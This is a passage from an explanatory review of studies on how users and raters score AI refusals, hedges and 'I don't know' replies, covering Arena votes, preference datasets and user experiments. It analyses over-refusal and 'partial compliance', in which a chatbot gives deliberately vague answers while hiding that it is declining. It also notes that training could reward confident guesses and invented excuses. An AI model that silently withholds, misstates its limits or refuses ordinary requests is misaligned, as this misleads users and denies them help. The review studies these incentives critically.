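Caoui covers newer models, using votes from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025. An AI judge labelled the tone of each reply as assertive, neutral or tentative. The tentative category included phrases such as "This might help", disclaimers and "I don't know". Holding constant the model and features such as length and formatting, a tentative tone lowered the value of a reply by about 0.2 compared with a neutral one, and an assertive tone lowered it by about 0.05. The scale is comparable to that of the reward gaps above. A tentative reply would get about 45% of the votes that picked a winner against an otherwise identical neutral reply.

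In Pasch's data, the penalty for a tentative tone is about a fifth of the gap for technical refusals, which is consistent with users penalizing disclaimers less than refusals. But many of the tentative replies presumably still gave an answer, so the penalty for a bare "I don't know" could be much larger.

The 2025 votes come from about 140,000 conversations released by LMArena (2025). The release covers 53 models, none of them from 2026. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still described it as the latest public release in September 2026, more than a year later.

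This gap matters because both models and users have changed. An assistant with web search can look up the gold price, so many of the technical refusals in Pasch's data would no longer occur. Users may also have become more demanding, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues based on repeated Arena votes on unchanged models. Higher standards could increase the penalty for refusing if users expect a model to answer more questions, or reduce it if they notice more of the false answers given by the other model.

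### The incentive to refuse less

Developers cite Arena rankings when they announce new models, so they have a reason to care about these votes. But a typical model in Pasch's data could have gained only a little by refusing less. Safety refusals were 2.7% of replies, and if each lowered the model's chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points, replacing them with answers would raise its overall win rate by about one point. Replacing the technical refusals would add about 0.7 points. A model that refused three times as often could gain three times as much.

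Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use LMArena votes to study how refusals affect competition between models. They assume that users pick the option they value most and infer those values from users' choices, an approach called discrete-choice modelling. Users decide whether to make a safe or a risky request, and which model gives the best response when some may refuse. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that proprietary models give better responses than open-source ones and have larger market shares, but also refuse more. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests.

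In an invented example, an answer from a proprietary model is worth 10 to a user, an answer from an open-source model is worth 7, and a refusal is worth nothing. On safe requests, both models answer, so the user chooses the proprietary one. On risky requests, the proprietary model refuses 40% of the time and the open-source model 10%, so their average values are 6 and 6.3, and the user is better off with the weaker model. If the proprietary developer cut its model's refusal rate to 35%, the average value would rise to 6.5 and the user would switch back.

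A common rule would remove this reason to refuse less. If both models had to refuse 40% of risky requests, the proprietary model's value would be 6 and the other's 4.2. If both refused 10%, the values would be 9 and 6.3. The proprietary model has the higher value in both cases, which is why Kireyev and Vitorino warn that uniform moderation could make the market more concentrated. A regulator might get fewer harmful answers but also less competition.

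These market shares come from choices on a free website. Caoui points out that Arena users face no switching costs and that the site doesn't include features such as email integration. The votes also don't reflect a developer's reasons for having a model refuse, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity over harmful answers. The incentive that Kireyev and Vitorino describe concerns risky requests, so it provides little evidence about whether a company gains by hiding a model's ignorance.

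Kireyev uses chat logs to examine whether refusals hurt a chatbot commercially, since dissatisfied users can leave. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compares how often users send another message after a refusal and after an answer, focusing on requests with at least a slight moderation risk. This comes closer to isolating the effect of a refusal than Pasch's comparison of votes.

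Kireyev obtained 13 precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The largest fall was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect, and the one for GPT-4.1-mini was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to +0.3 points.

Continuing a conversation is an imperfect sign of satisfaction, because some users leave once they have what they need and others stay to argue. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was 8 points in favour of refusing, with a very wide margin of error. Kireyev attributes this result to users who retried the request.

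Losing users over refusals may matter most to companies that build apps, such as companion chatbots and customer-service tools, on another developer's model. They can't change how often the model refuses, but they can move to another provider. If refusals drive their users away, these companies have a reason to pick a model that refuses less, and model developers have a reason to offer one.

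## Does preference data put a cost on admitting doubt?

Answers that express doubt do slightly worse in preference data. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of doubt and certainty, and found hedges slightly more often in rejected texts than in chosen ones. Raters may dislike hearing that a model is unsure, or they may be noticing that hedged answers really are worse.

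### Hedges in four older datasets

All four datasets date from 2023 or earlier. The OpenAssistant project trained a public reward model on them, and that model also gave hedges low scores. OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons contains answers to questions, and its Summarize with Feedback contains summaries. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless contains conversations with an assistant. The fourth, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, is synthetic, judging by its name, so its labels may not record human choices.

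| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, such as "I'm not sure" | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Emphatic certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain" | 2.72% | 2.95% |

In 1,000 pairs, about 45 of the chosen texts and 50 of the rejected ones would contain a hedge. Both differences in the table are statistically significant.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the types of wording with each other. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty. But raters preferred plain wording to both alternatives by the same margin, so part of the penalty may reflect a dislike of any comment on how sure the model is, and only the 8% difference between hedged and emphatic texts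 concerns doubt in particular.

The three margins are also hard to reconcile. If plain texts beat emphatic ones by 9% and emphatic ones beat hedged ones by 8%, then under the Bradley–Terry model plain texts should beat hedged ones by about 17%, but the actual margin is 9%. The three comparisons probably draw on different prompts, so each margin is only a rough estimate.

Even so, the penalty for hedging is much smaller than the one for refusing. If "9% less often" means that hedged texts won 45.5% of their comparisons with plain ones and lost the rest, the reward gap is about 0.18. In Pasch's Arena data, the gap was about 1.05 for technical refusals and 1.83 for safety refusals. A hedge would therefore lower the reward about a sixth as much as a technical refusal and a tenth as much as a safety refusal, although the raters and prompts were different.

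The word counts have several weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues developed their lists of 105 expressions of doubt and 76 of certainty from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and the same words can mean something different elsewhere. In a summary, for example, "I'm not sure" may express the doubts of the person who wrote the original text. The comparison also doesn't control for length or for which model wrote the text. Long texts have more room for a hedge, and raters often like long texts, which would hide some of the penalty for hedging. Weak models may hedge more and lose for other reasons, which would make the penalty look larger than it is.

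Caoui's estimate of about 0.2 for a tentative tone, which does control for length and model, is close to the 0.18 from the older datasets. The match may be partly coincidence, since Caoui's category covers more than hedges.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which compares the features of replies that people and AI judges reward, seems to point the other way. One feature is a focus on concrete structures and measurable processes "rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty". All three AI judges tended to prefer replies with this feature, while human judges leaned towards replies that embraced uncertainty. But the feature describes a reply's whole outlook, such as advice to accept that plans may change. A person could like that advice and still mark down a hedged fact such as "I think it's 30 September".

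### How confident wording hides errors

Raters can only penalise a false answer if they notice the error, and they seem less likely to notice it when the wording is confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked five models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. They used hidden instructions to change the tone, telling the model in one case to reply "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it didn't know the topic, and in another to be authoritative and persuasive.

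Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, scored overall quality from 1 to 5 and rated how assertive the replies were. The researchers checked 300 of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Instruction to the model | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Replies with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
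| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out replies that refused. For every 100 replies the researchers would have marked as wrong, the crowdworkers would have marked about 57 when the replies were cautious, but only nine when they were authoritative. The crowdworkers rated the authoritative replies the most accurate of the three groups, while the researchers found them the least accurate.

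The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking each pair of replies for seven kinds of error. Median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair.

The error rates the researchers found themselves are less reliable than those the crowdworkers found. The researchers' percentages match counts of about 6 in 48 cautious replies, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. With so few replies, chance could explain why the error rate for cautious replies was about half that for authoritative ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing. However, a lower rate for cautious replies is plausible, because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

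A poor first impression may also lead raters to see errors that aren't there. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply to a different prompt as an attention check. The crowdworkers rightly marked these replies as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A hesitant tone could have a similar effect.

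In that earlier experiment, crowdworkers rated 900 replies for quality, and a different group marked ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Refusals are also easier to spot. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.94 on whether a reply refused and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Raters are therefore more likely to penalize a model for declining to answer than for guessing wrong.

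Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68, and replies written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores. The instruction also changed the content of the replies, so these results don't prove that raters disliked the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain regular gin. It then described distillation in general terms and suggested a recipe website. The authoritative version listed ingredients and steps. Anyone who wanted to make sloe gin had good reason to prefer that version, even if its tone had been less confident.

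### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Psychological research on human advisers suggests that the form of a hedge matters. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). They gave participants advice about an uncertain event, often a sports game, and then had them rate the advice or choose between two advisers.

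Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes three ways advisers worded a prediction. Some said, "The Chicago Cubs will win this game." Others began the same prediction with "I am not sure, but I think", and participants rated them less favourably. A third version gave the Cubs a 57% chance of winning. Participants rated advice that gave a probability at least as highly as a flat prediction, and when they had to choose between two advisers, most picked the one whose advice included uncertainty.

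Score ranges and phrases such as "more likely to win" had much the same effect as percentages. The exception was "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

An adviser who says "I'm not sure" is describing themselves rather than the game. Saying "a 57% chance" describes the game, and may even make the adviser look more expert, since it takes some knowledge to put a number on the odds. Personal wording may also make an adviser less credible even when it expresses no doubt, as *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports in its title.

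This result may not carry over to questions with a settled answer. Nobody knows the score of a game before it starts, so giving a range shows good judgement. But Kalai's birthday is a fact, so "between September and December" may sound like ignorance. A model could still describe the evidence instead of itself, for example by replying that public sources don't give a date.

Raters can also disagree about how much doubt a hedge expresses. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on uncertainty in human and machine language, reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. A rater who reads "possible" as 17% will find an answer much less useful than one who reads it as 89%.

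### Liking an answer and relying on it

People's ratings of an uncertain adviser can differ from whether they follow the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured what people did. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a prediction, saw another from a statistical model or a human adviser, and could earn money for accuracy. In most of the studies, they then chose which prediction to submit. Some participants saw advice with a single number, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others saw the same number along with a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

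Adding the range made people slightly more likely to follow the advice, by about 3 percentage points across the sports studies. The effect was positive in all but one of the 12 studies, though it wasn't always statistically significant. A range may help because it lets people check their own guess. For example, someone who predicted 70 points can see that this is unlikely according to the model.

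"I'm not sure, but..." gives readers no such help, and it makes them rely on the answer less. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. The hedged and unhedged versions of each answer were otherwise identical.

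| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

People who saw "I'm not sure" agreed with the AI less and answered more questions correctly than those who saw no hedges. They were also about a third of a point less willing to use the system. A developer who trained the system on that willingness would therefore remove the hedges that had made people's answers more accurate. People without the AI answered the most questions correctly, partly because the system was wrong half the time.

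The impersonal "It's not clear" didn't reduce willingness to use the system, which fits the distinction between unsure advisers and uncertain advice. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on agreement or accuracy when they compared the phrase with no hedges. But people who saw it agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones. The phrase may therefore make people more careful without making them dislike the system, but the evidence is mixed.

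When an answer contains no hedge, people tend to assume that the model is sure. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" about as often. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Deleting a hedge can therefore affect a user almost as much as adding "I'm certain".

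Hedging had a much larger effect here than in the medical experiment, probably because participants had only the opening words to judge by. People who can read a full answer with links to sources have other reasons to believe it.

Users may come to value hedges once they find out which answers were right. In another version of the capital-cities game, participants received feedback over 50 rounds. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, participants soon learned to rely on almost none of those answers. If the AI was emphatic about five wrong answers early on, participants were only 86% accurate in the later rounds, where its wording matched its accuracy. If it instead hedged five right answers early on, they later reached 98%. These groups had only 25 people each, but the result agrees with research on human speakers. Ulmer and colleagues report that confident speakers lose credibility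 when they turn out to be wrong, and that trust in hedged statements holds up better.

Preference ratings usually miss this benefit. A rater compares two replies, votes and moves on, often without learning whether the confident one was right.

### Bias or a fair verdict

Raters may have good reason to mark hedged answers down. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with many different prompts encouraging the models to express their confidence. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for random guessing.

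A difference in accuracy could lead raters to favor certain-sounding answers even if they don't care about tone. Suppose a rater compares a certain-sounding answer with a hedged one, picks the right answer when only one is right, and otherwise picks at random. If the certain-sounding answer has a 53% chance of being right and the hedged one has a 32% chance, independently of each other, the certain-sounding one wins 60.5% of the time and the hedged one 39.5%, a gap of 21 percentage points. A rater who notices only one error in five would produce a gap of about 4 points.

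The 8% gap between hedged and emphatic texts lies between these two figures, so unbiased raters could have produced it if they noticed some errors and missed others. The calculation doesn't show that they did. The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, which are unlike most prompts in the preference datasets. Two answers to the same question also tend to be right or wrong together, which would shrink the gap that accuracy can explain.

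The crowdworkers' ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiment are harder to defend. The crowdworkers found more factual errors in cautious replies than in authoritative ones, while the researchers found fewer. A possible explanation is that the models had been told to sound unsure about everything, so their hedging didn't indicate whether a reply was accurate. Someone who has learned that hedged answers are often wrong would misjudge these replies.

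Whether it is a mistake to prefer a guess to "I don't know" also depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs c, and no answer is worth 0. If the user relies on an answer that has a probability p of being right, its expected value is:

p − c(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the number of points lost for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1. In the capital-cities game with feedback, a wrong answer lost as much as a right one earned, so c was 1 and p had to be above 50%. An answer with a 32% chance of being right would have an expected score of −0.36, so "I don't know" would be better. In a pub quiz where a wrong answer loses only 0.25, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.15. A rater who imagines the quiz and one who imagines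 a question about a dog's medicine can reasonably rank the same two replies in opposite orders.

A hedged guess can be better than an unhedged guess or no answer if the user heeds the hedge. The user can check the answer when an error would be serious and otherwise use it unchecked. Scoring it below the same guess without the hedge is therefore hard to justify on grounds of usefulness, unless the hedge is misleading or the user can't check the answer.

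To separate bias from fair judgment, researchers need to hold correctness fixed. For hedges, this means showing raters the same answer with and without the expression of doubt. Kim and colleagues did this and found that "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system. This supports the bias explanation but doesn't prove it. The hedges were assigned at random, so they didn't help participants tell which answers were wrong, and that is a fair reason to want a different system. Participants also rated the system as a whole rather than choosing between two replies.

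For abstentions, the equivalent test is whether raters rank "I don't know" below a wrong answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports lower satisfaction with refusals than with hallucinations, but what this means depends on whether people know the hallucination is false. If they believe it, they misjudge which reply is more useful, and better fact-checking would change their ratings. Fact-checking won't help if they know it is false and still prefer it, because they are then rewarding the attempt to answer.

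An experiment could distinguish these cases by showing the same pairs to two groups of raters and giving only one group the correct answers. The replies in each pair would also need to be similar in length and courtesy, since raters might prefer a friendly paragraph to a bare "I don't know" for reasons unrelated to honesty.

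## Does the way a refusal is worded change how it is rated?

People rate a flat "I can't answer that" far below a reply that declines the same request but adds something useful. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues measured this difference by varying the replies to the same questions. Their experiment covers safety refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about how people rate "I don't know".

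### Five replies to the same question

The researchers had GPT-4o write five replies to each of 20 questions, ranging from a full answer to a flat refusal. Each question came with two motives, one harmless and one malicious. For "How can I check someone's academic achievements?", the harmless motive was to verify a job candidate's education as an employer, and the malicious one was to get into a university's database without permission. Participants read one of the motives, imagined it was their own, and rated the reply.

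Each of the 480 participants used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive. For some participants, the chatbots answered the harmless users and declined to help the malicious ones, and for the others they did the reverse. Each participant rated four full answers and four other replies, each of a different type, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

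| Reply | What it does | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without saying that it is declining | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 |
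| Flat refusal | Declines without a reason | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 |

The top row shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 7. The other rows show regression coefficients, which here are differences from the top row. A flat refusal scored about 1.7 for helpfulness, close to the minimum, while partial compliance scored about 4, the middle of the scale. On all three measures, partial compliance lowered scores by about two-fifths as much as a flat refusal did.

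Compared with a flat refusal, giving a reason raised transparency ratings by 1.5 points but helpfulness ratings by only 0.6, while offering an alternative raised both by about 0.9. Satisfaction rose about equally with either approach, so a developer choosing between them would have to decide whether it matters more that users understand the refusal or that they get some help.

### Harmless and malicious motives

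Full compliance scored highest for both malicious and harmless motives. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones, but they base this on a flawed regression. It includes the motive, the type of reply and whether the chatbot treated the motive correctly. The first two determine the third, so the coefficients for these variables have no unique values and the regression can't separate their effects.

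Adding up the coefficients for each combination of motive and reply avoids the problem. If both motives had equal numbers of ratings, the average scores were:

| Reply | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Transparency, harmless motive | Transparency, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
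| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Participants were about 0.6 points more satisfied with flat and explained refusals when the motive was malicious, perhaps because they felt that someone planning harm had less reason to complain. The motive made little difference to their satisfaction with partial compliance.

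People preferred full answers even when the user had malicious plans, rating them about 5.8 out of 7 for ethical appropriateness, compared with 4.1 for flat refusals. But the questions included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and the researchers checked that no reply contained harmful content. Refusing to explain how vaccines work does little to stop someone who plans to lie about them. The ratings therefore mostly show how people react when a chatbot declines an ordinary question. The penalty for refusing could be smaller when the request is dangerous in itself.

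The participants were also playing a malicious role, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in it. Someone who did might give a high score because the imagined fraudster got what he wanted. All the participants lived in the United States, so people elsewhere may react differently.

### Partial compliance and honesty

Of the ways an AI can decline a request, raters like partial compliance best, where the AI doesn't disclose that it is declining. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They told GPT-4o not to mention refusing any part of the request or any limits to the reply, and describe the result as an "illusion of compliance".

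A reply that offers only general remarks can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because people usually assume that an answer is the best the speaker can give. One of the 20 questions asks how to recover deleted messages from a phone, and the harmless motive is to rescue a relative's family photos and messages. After a flat refusal, this user would at least know to look elsewhere, but a few general remarks about backups could leave them thinking that nothing more can be done.

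Participants noticed that partial compliance gave them less. They rated it 1.34 points below a full answer on how far the chatbot had complied, compared with 4.18 points below for a flat refusal. None of the ten survey questions covered whether the chatbot had held something back on purpose, so a participant could have noticed a thin answer and blamed it on a weak model. Participants had also seen full answers to other questions, which made thin ones easier to spot than they would be for someone with a single question.

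The transparency scores suggest that many participants didn't realise the chatbot was silently refusing when it gave a vague reply. The survey asked how transparent the reply seemed "in its decision-making about what to disclose". Partial compliance, the vague reply, scored 4.41, and a refusal that openly gave its reason scored 4.25. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the explained refusal should have scored much higher if participants had recognised the vague reply as a refusal. Transparency was also closely correlated with satisfaction and helpfulness, so participants may instead have given high scores for everything to replies they liked.

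One argument for partial compliance is that people often soften a refusal by being vague, which research cited by Zheng and colleagues treats as ordinary politeness. Another is that a vague reply avoids accusing a harmless user of bad intentions. But these benefits may not depend on hiding the refusal, since a chatbot could give the same general information and add, "I've left out the specific steps."

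The experiment didn't include a partially compliant reply that openly said what it was refusing. Partial compliance stays closer to the user's request than redirection does, and it also leaves out the refusal, so it's unclear from the scores which difference people liked. If an open version scored about as well as partial compliance, developers could be honest with little loss in satisfaction. If it scored well below the 4.1 for partial compliance and closer to the 2.8 for redirection, raters would be rewarding replies for hiding the refusal.

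Concealing a refusal may also work less well in a real conversation. Participants rated one pre-written reply at a time, but a user can ask for details and discover that the chatbot won't give them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which looks at conversations about mental health, argues for studying refusals as experiences that develop over a conversation.

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 current models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that most refusals were explicit and passed moral judgement on the request. They warn that such refusals can make users feel ashamed or provoked. Only 4% of replies gave part of what the user had asked for, but this category would exclude many of the vague replies in Zheng's experiment because it requires some of the actual content. Training may discourage vague replies, since the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested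 often ranked partial compliance last.

### When the model says it is unable to answer

Reasons and alternatives also seem to help when a model cites its own limits. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on technical limitations and the other on policy restrictions. People found the baseline, a brief denial with no reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated the "diverting" style, which points the user towards something else.

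A refusal that cites a technical limitation doesn't always mean that the AI doesn't know the answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues tested a refusal much closer to "I don't know". In February 2026, they showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with pre-written answers that were correct, false or "I'm unable to answer that question." Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. In half of the groups that saw refusals, the sentence continued with a reason, either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information".

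| Answer | Satisfaction (1–5), two refusals in 18 | Satisfaction (1–5), four refusals in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| False | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Refusal with a reason | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the chatbot refused twice, giving a reason closed about two-fifths of the rating gap between a bare refusal and a false answer. Which reason it gave didn't matter. When it refused four times, the gain shrank to 0.18 points and was no longer statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for frequent refusals. But people who saw four refusals also read each reason twice in nearly the same words, so they may have tired of the stock phrases. A chatbot that gave a specific reason each time might do better.

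Even refusals that included a reason scored more than a point below false answers. This was only partly because participants believed the false answers, which they rated about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 for correct ones. A score near the middle of the scale suggests they were unsure, so they seem to have preferred an answer they half believed to a refusal.

The choice of questions may have made the refusals look worse. The researchers avoided obscure subjects and asked about everyday ones, such as whether American lawyers can lie for their clients. Participants could reasonably expect an AI to know the answers and mark it down for not giving them. People might be more forgiving if an AI didn't know an obscure fact, such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

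The reasons weren't true. The researchers assigned them to questions for which they already had a correct answer, so a higher score shows only that people liked being given a reason. A model trained on these ratings could learn to produce plausible excuses as easily as honest accounts of what it lacks.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) also used doubtful reasons for refusing. They adapted Wester's styles for a chatbot that refused ordinary requests from 22 creative writers, to make them think about how much they relied on AI. In one example, the chatbot said it lacked the human experience needed to construct a meaningful story outline, although it ran on GPT-4o, which can write one. The study was based on interviews and has no scores to compare. The writers' reactions varied with the stage of the work, their beliefs about good writing and the role they gave the AI, so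 a style that does best on average may suit some people badly.

### Disliking a refusal without disliking the assistant

Low scores for individual refusals didn't carry over to ratings of the chatbot as a whole. After the 18 questions, Nahar and colleagues asked participants how competent, trustworthy and useful the chatbot was, among other qualities, and found no significant difference between the groups. However, participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the chatbot that never refused about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale.

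People disliked individual refusals but thought just as well of a chatbot that sometimes refused. Preference data would record the dislike and not the overall opinion, because they rate individual replies. However, the result comes from a session of about 17 minutes, and people who rely on a chatbot every day may lose patience with its refusals.

Participants' general opinions of refusals were also more favorable than their scores, perhaps because people can approve of caution in general and still be annoyed when their own question goes unanswered. They mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, with an average of 4.1 out of 5. The item is marked as reverse-coded, so this reading assumes that the published average uses the original answers.

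### Partial answers from a model that doesn't know

Nahar and colleagues tested only the effect of adding a reason, and left partial answers, redirections and clarifying questions to future work. It is therefore still unclear whether raters would score "I don't know" higher if it came with a source to consult or a partial answer. The closest evidence comes from safety refusals, and it suggests that both additions would help.

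Ratings of safety refusals may be a poor guide to how raters score partial answers in particular. In a safety refusal, the model leaves out something it could have said. A model that replies "Sometime in autumn" when asked for Kalai's birthday may be giving everything it knows, or it may know the exact date and be evading the question. A rater who sees only the reply can't tell which, and would probably give the same score in both cases unless the model adds that it doesn't know the exact date. Nobody has yet measured whether adding this would raise or lower the score.

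## Do experts score declining differently from crowdworkers?

A rater who knows Adam Kalai's birthday can tell when an AI guesses it wrong, while a rater who doesn't know it may prefer the guess to an honest "I don't know". Experts should therefore score replies that decline higher than crowdworkers do, if they notice more errors and don't dislike declining for some other reason. Some evidence suggests that experts do notice more errors, but hardly any evidence compares how the two groups score declining.

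### Why noticing errors matters

As an illustration, suppose a rater gives 1 point to an answer that looks right, −1 to an answer with an error the rater notices, and 0 to a reply that declines. The model is right with probability p, and the rater notices an error with probability d. A share d(1 − p) of the answers then earns −1 and the rest earn 1, so the average score for answering is:

[1 − d(1 − p)] − d(1 − p) = 1 − 2d(1 − p)

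Declining scores higher only when this average is below zero, which means that p is below 1 − 1/(2d).

| Share of errors the rater notices (d) | Declining scores higher if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 50% or less | Never |

If a rater misses half of all errors, even a model that is always wrong averages zero, so guessing scores no worse than declining. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.4 with a rater who notices every error and +0.16 with one who notices 60% of them. It would therefore learn to decline if trained on the first rater's scores and to guess if trained on the second's.

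The illustration relies on two unsafe assumptions, that raters never mistake a right answer for a wrong one and that experts and laypeople both give declining a neutral score.

### How many errors laypeople notice

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of d. The researchers showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice, and asked whether the advice was accurate. For those five, the share of participants who disagreed that the advice was accurate was 77% for heartburn, 71% for a child's fever, 58% for a rash, and 42% each for chest pain and a headache with visual disturbance.

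Across the five, participants rejected 58% of the inaccurate advice. At that rate (d = 0.58), declining would score higher than answering only if the model had less than about a 14% chance of being right. For chest pain, where bad advice can be most dangerous, declining would never score higher.

The 14% threshold depends heavily on how neutral responses are scored. It counts them as approval, and they made up about a fifth of the responses to inaccurate advice. Participants also wrongly rejected about 14% of the accurate advice. If neutral responses earn 0 and the calculation includes these wrong rejections, the threshold rises to about 36%.

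Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was inaccurate themselves, and no clinician checked their decisions. Their question also prompted participants to look for errors, while asking raters to pick the more helpful reply doesn't. Paid raters may therefore notice fewer errors than these participants did, especially when a reply sounds authoritative, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), laypeople's trust also depended only weakly on accuracy. Participants gave accurate AI answers an average trust score of 4.26, inaccurate ones 4.06, and doctors' answers 3.85. With ratings like these, being right would raise a model's score only slightly, and there would be little incentive for it to decline when it was likely to be wrong.

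### Patients and specialists rating the same answers

A direct comparison requires both groups to answer the same question about the same replies. Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, using 100 questions that patients had posted on a German health website. They collected the doctors' answers from the site and generated new ones with ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 at the time. In total, 64 patients and 15 specialists rated the answers from one to five stars on whether they would have helped.

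Specialists and patients both preferred ChatGPT's answers to the doctors'. They differed over 16 ChatGPT answers that at least one specialist had flagged as potentially harmful. Specialists gave these an average of 3.93 for usefulness, compared with 4.59 for the rest, while patients rated the two sets about equally. Spotting some of the faults required specialised knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

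This fits the idea that experts mark down bad answers that laypeople accept. However, the specialists who flagged the harm also scored usefulness, so part of the gap is built into the comparison. The specialists also disagreed about which answers were harmful. Three judged each answer, and for 15 of the 16, only one of the three flagged it.

If all 16 flagged answers were harmful, a typical specialist noticed only 35% of them, few enough that guessing would still score better than declining in the illustration. If some of the lone flags were false alarms, specialists noticed a larger share of the harmful answers but also penalised some sound advice.

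The experiment also provides little evidence about declining, because the researchers wanted to hide which answers came from ChatGPT. They told it to write as if it were a physician and deleted phrases such as "I am not a physician", so neither group could raise or lower a score for that kind of disclaimer.

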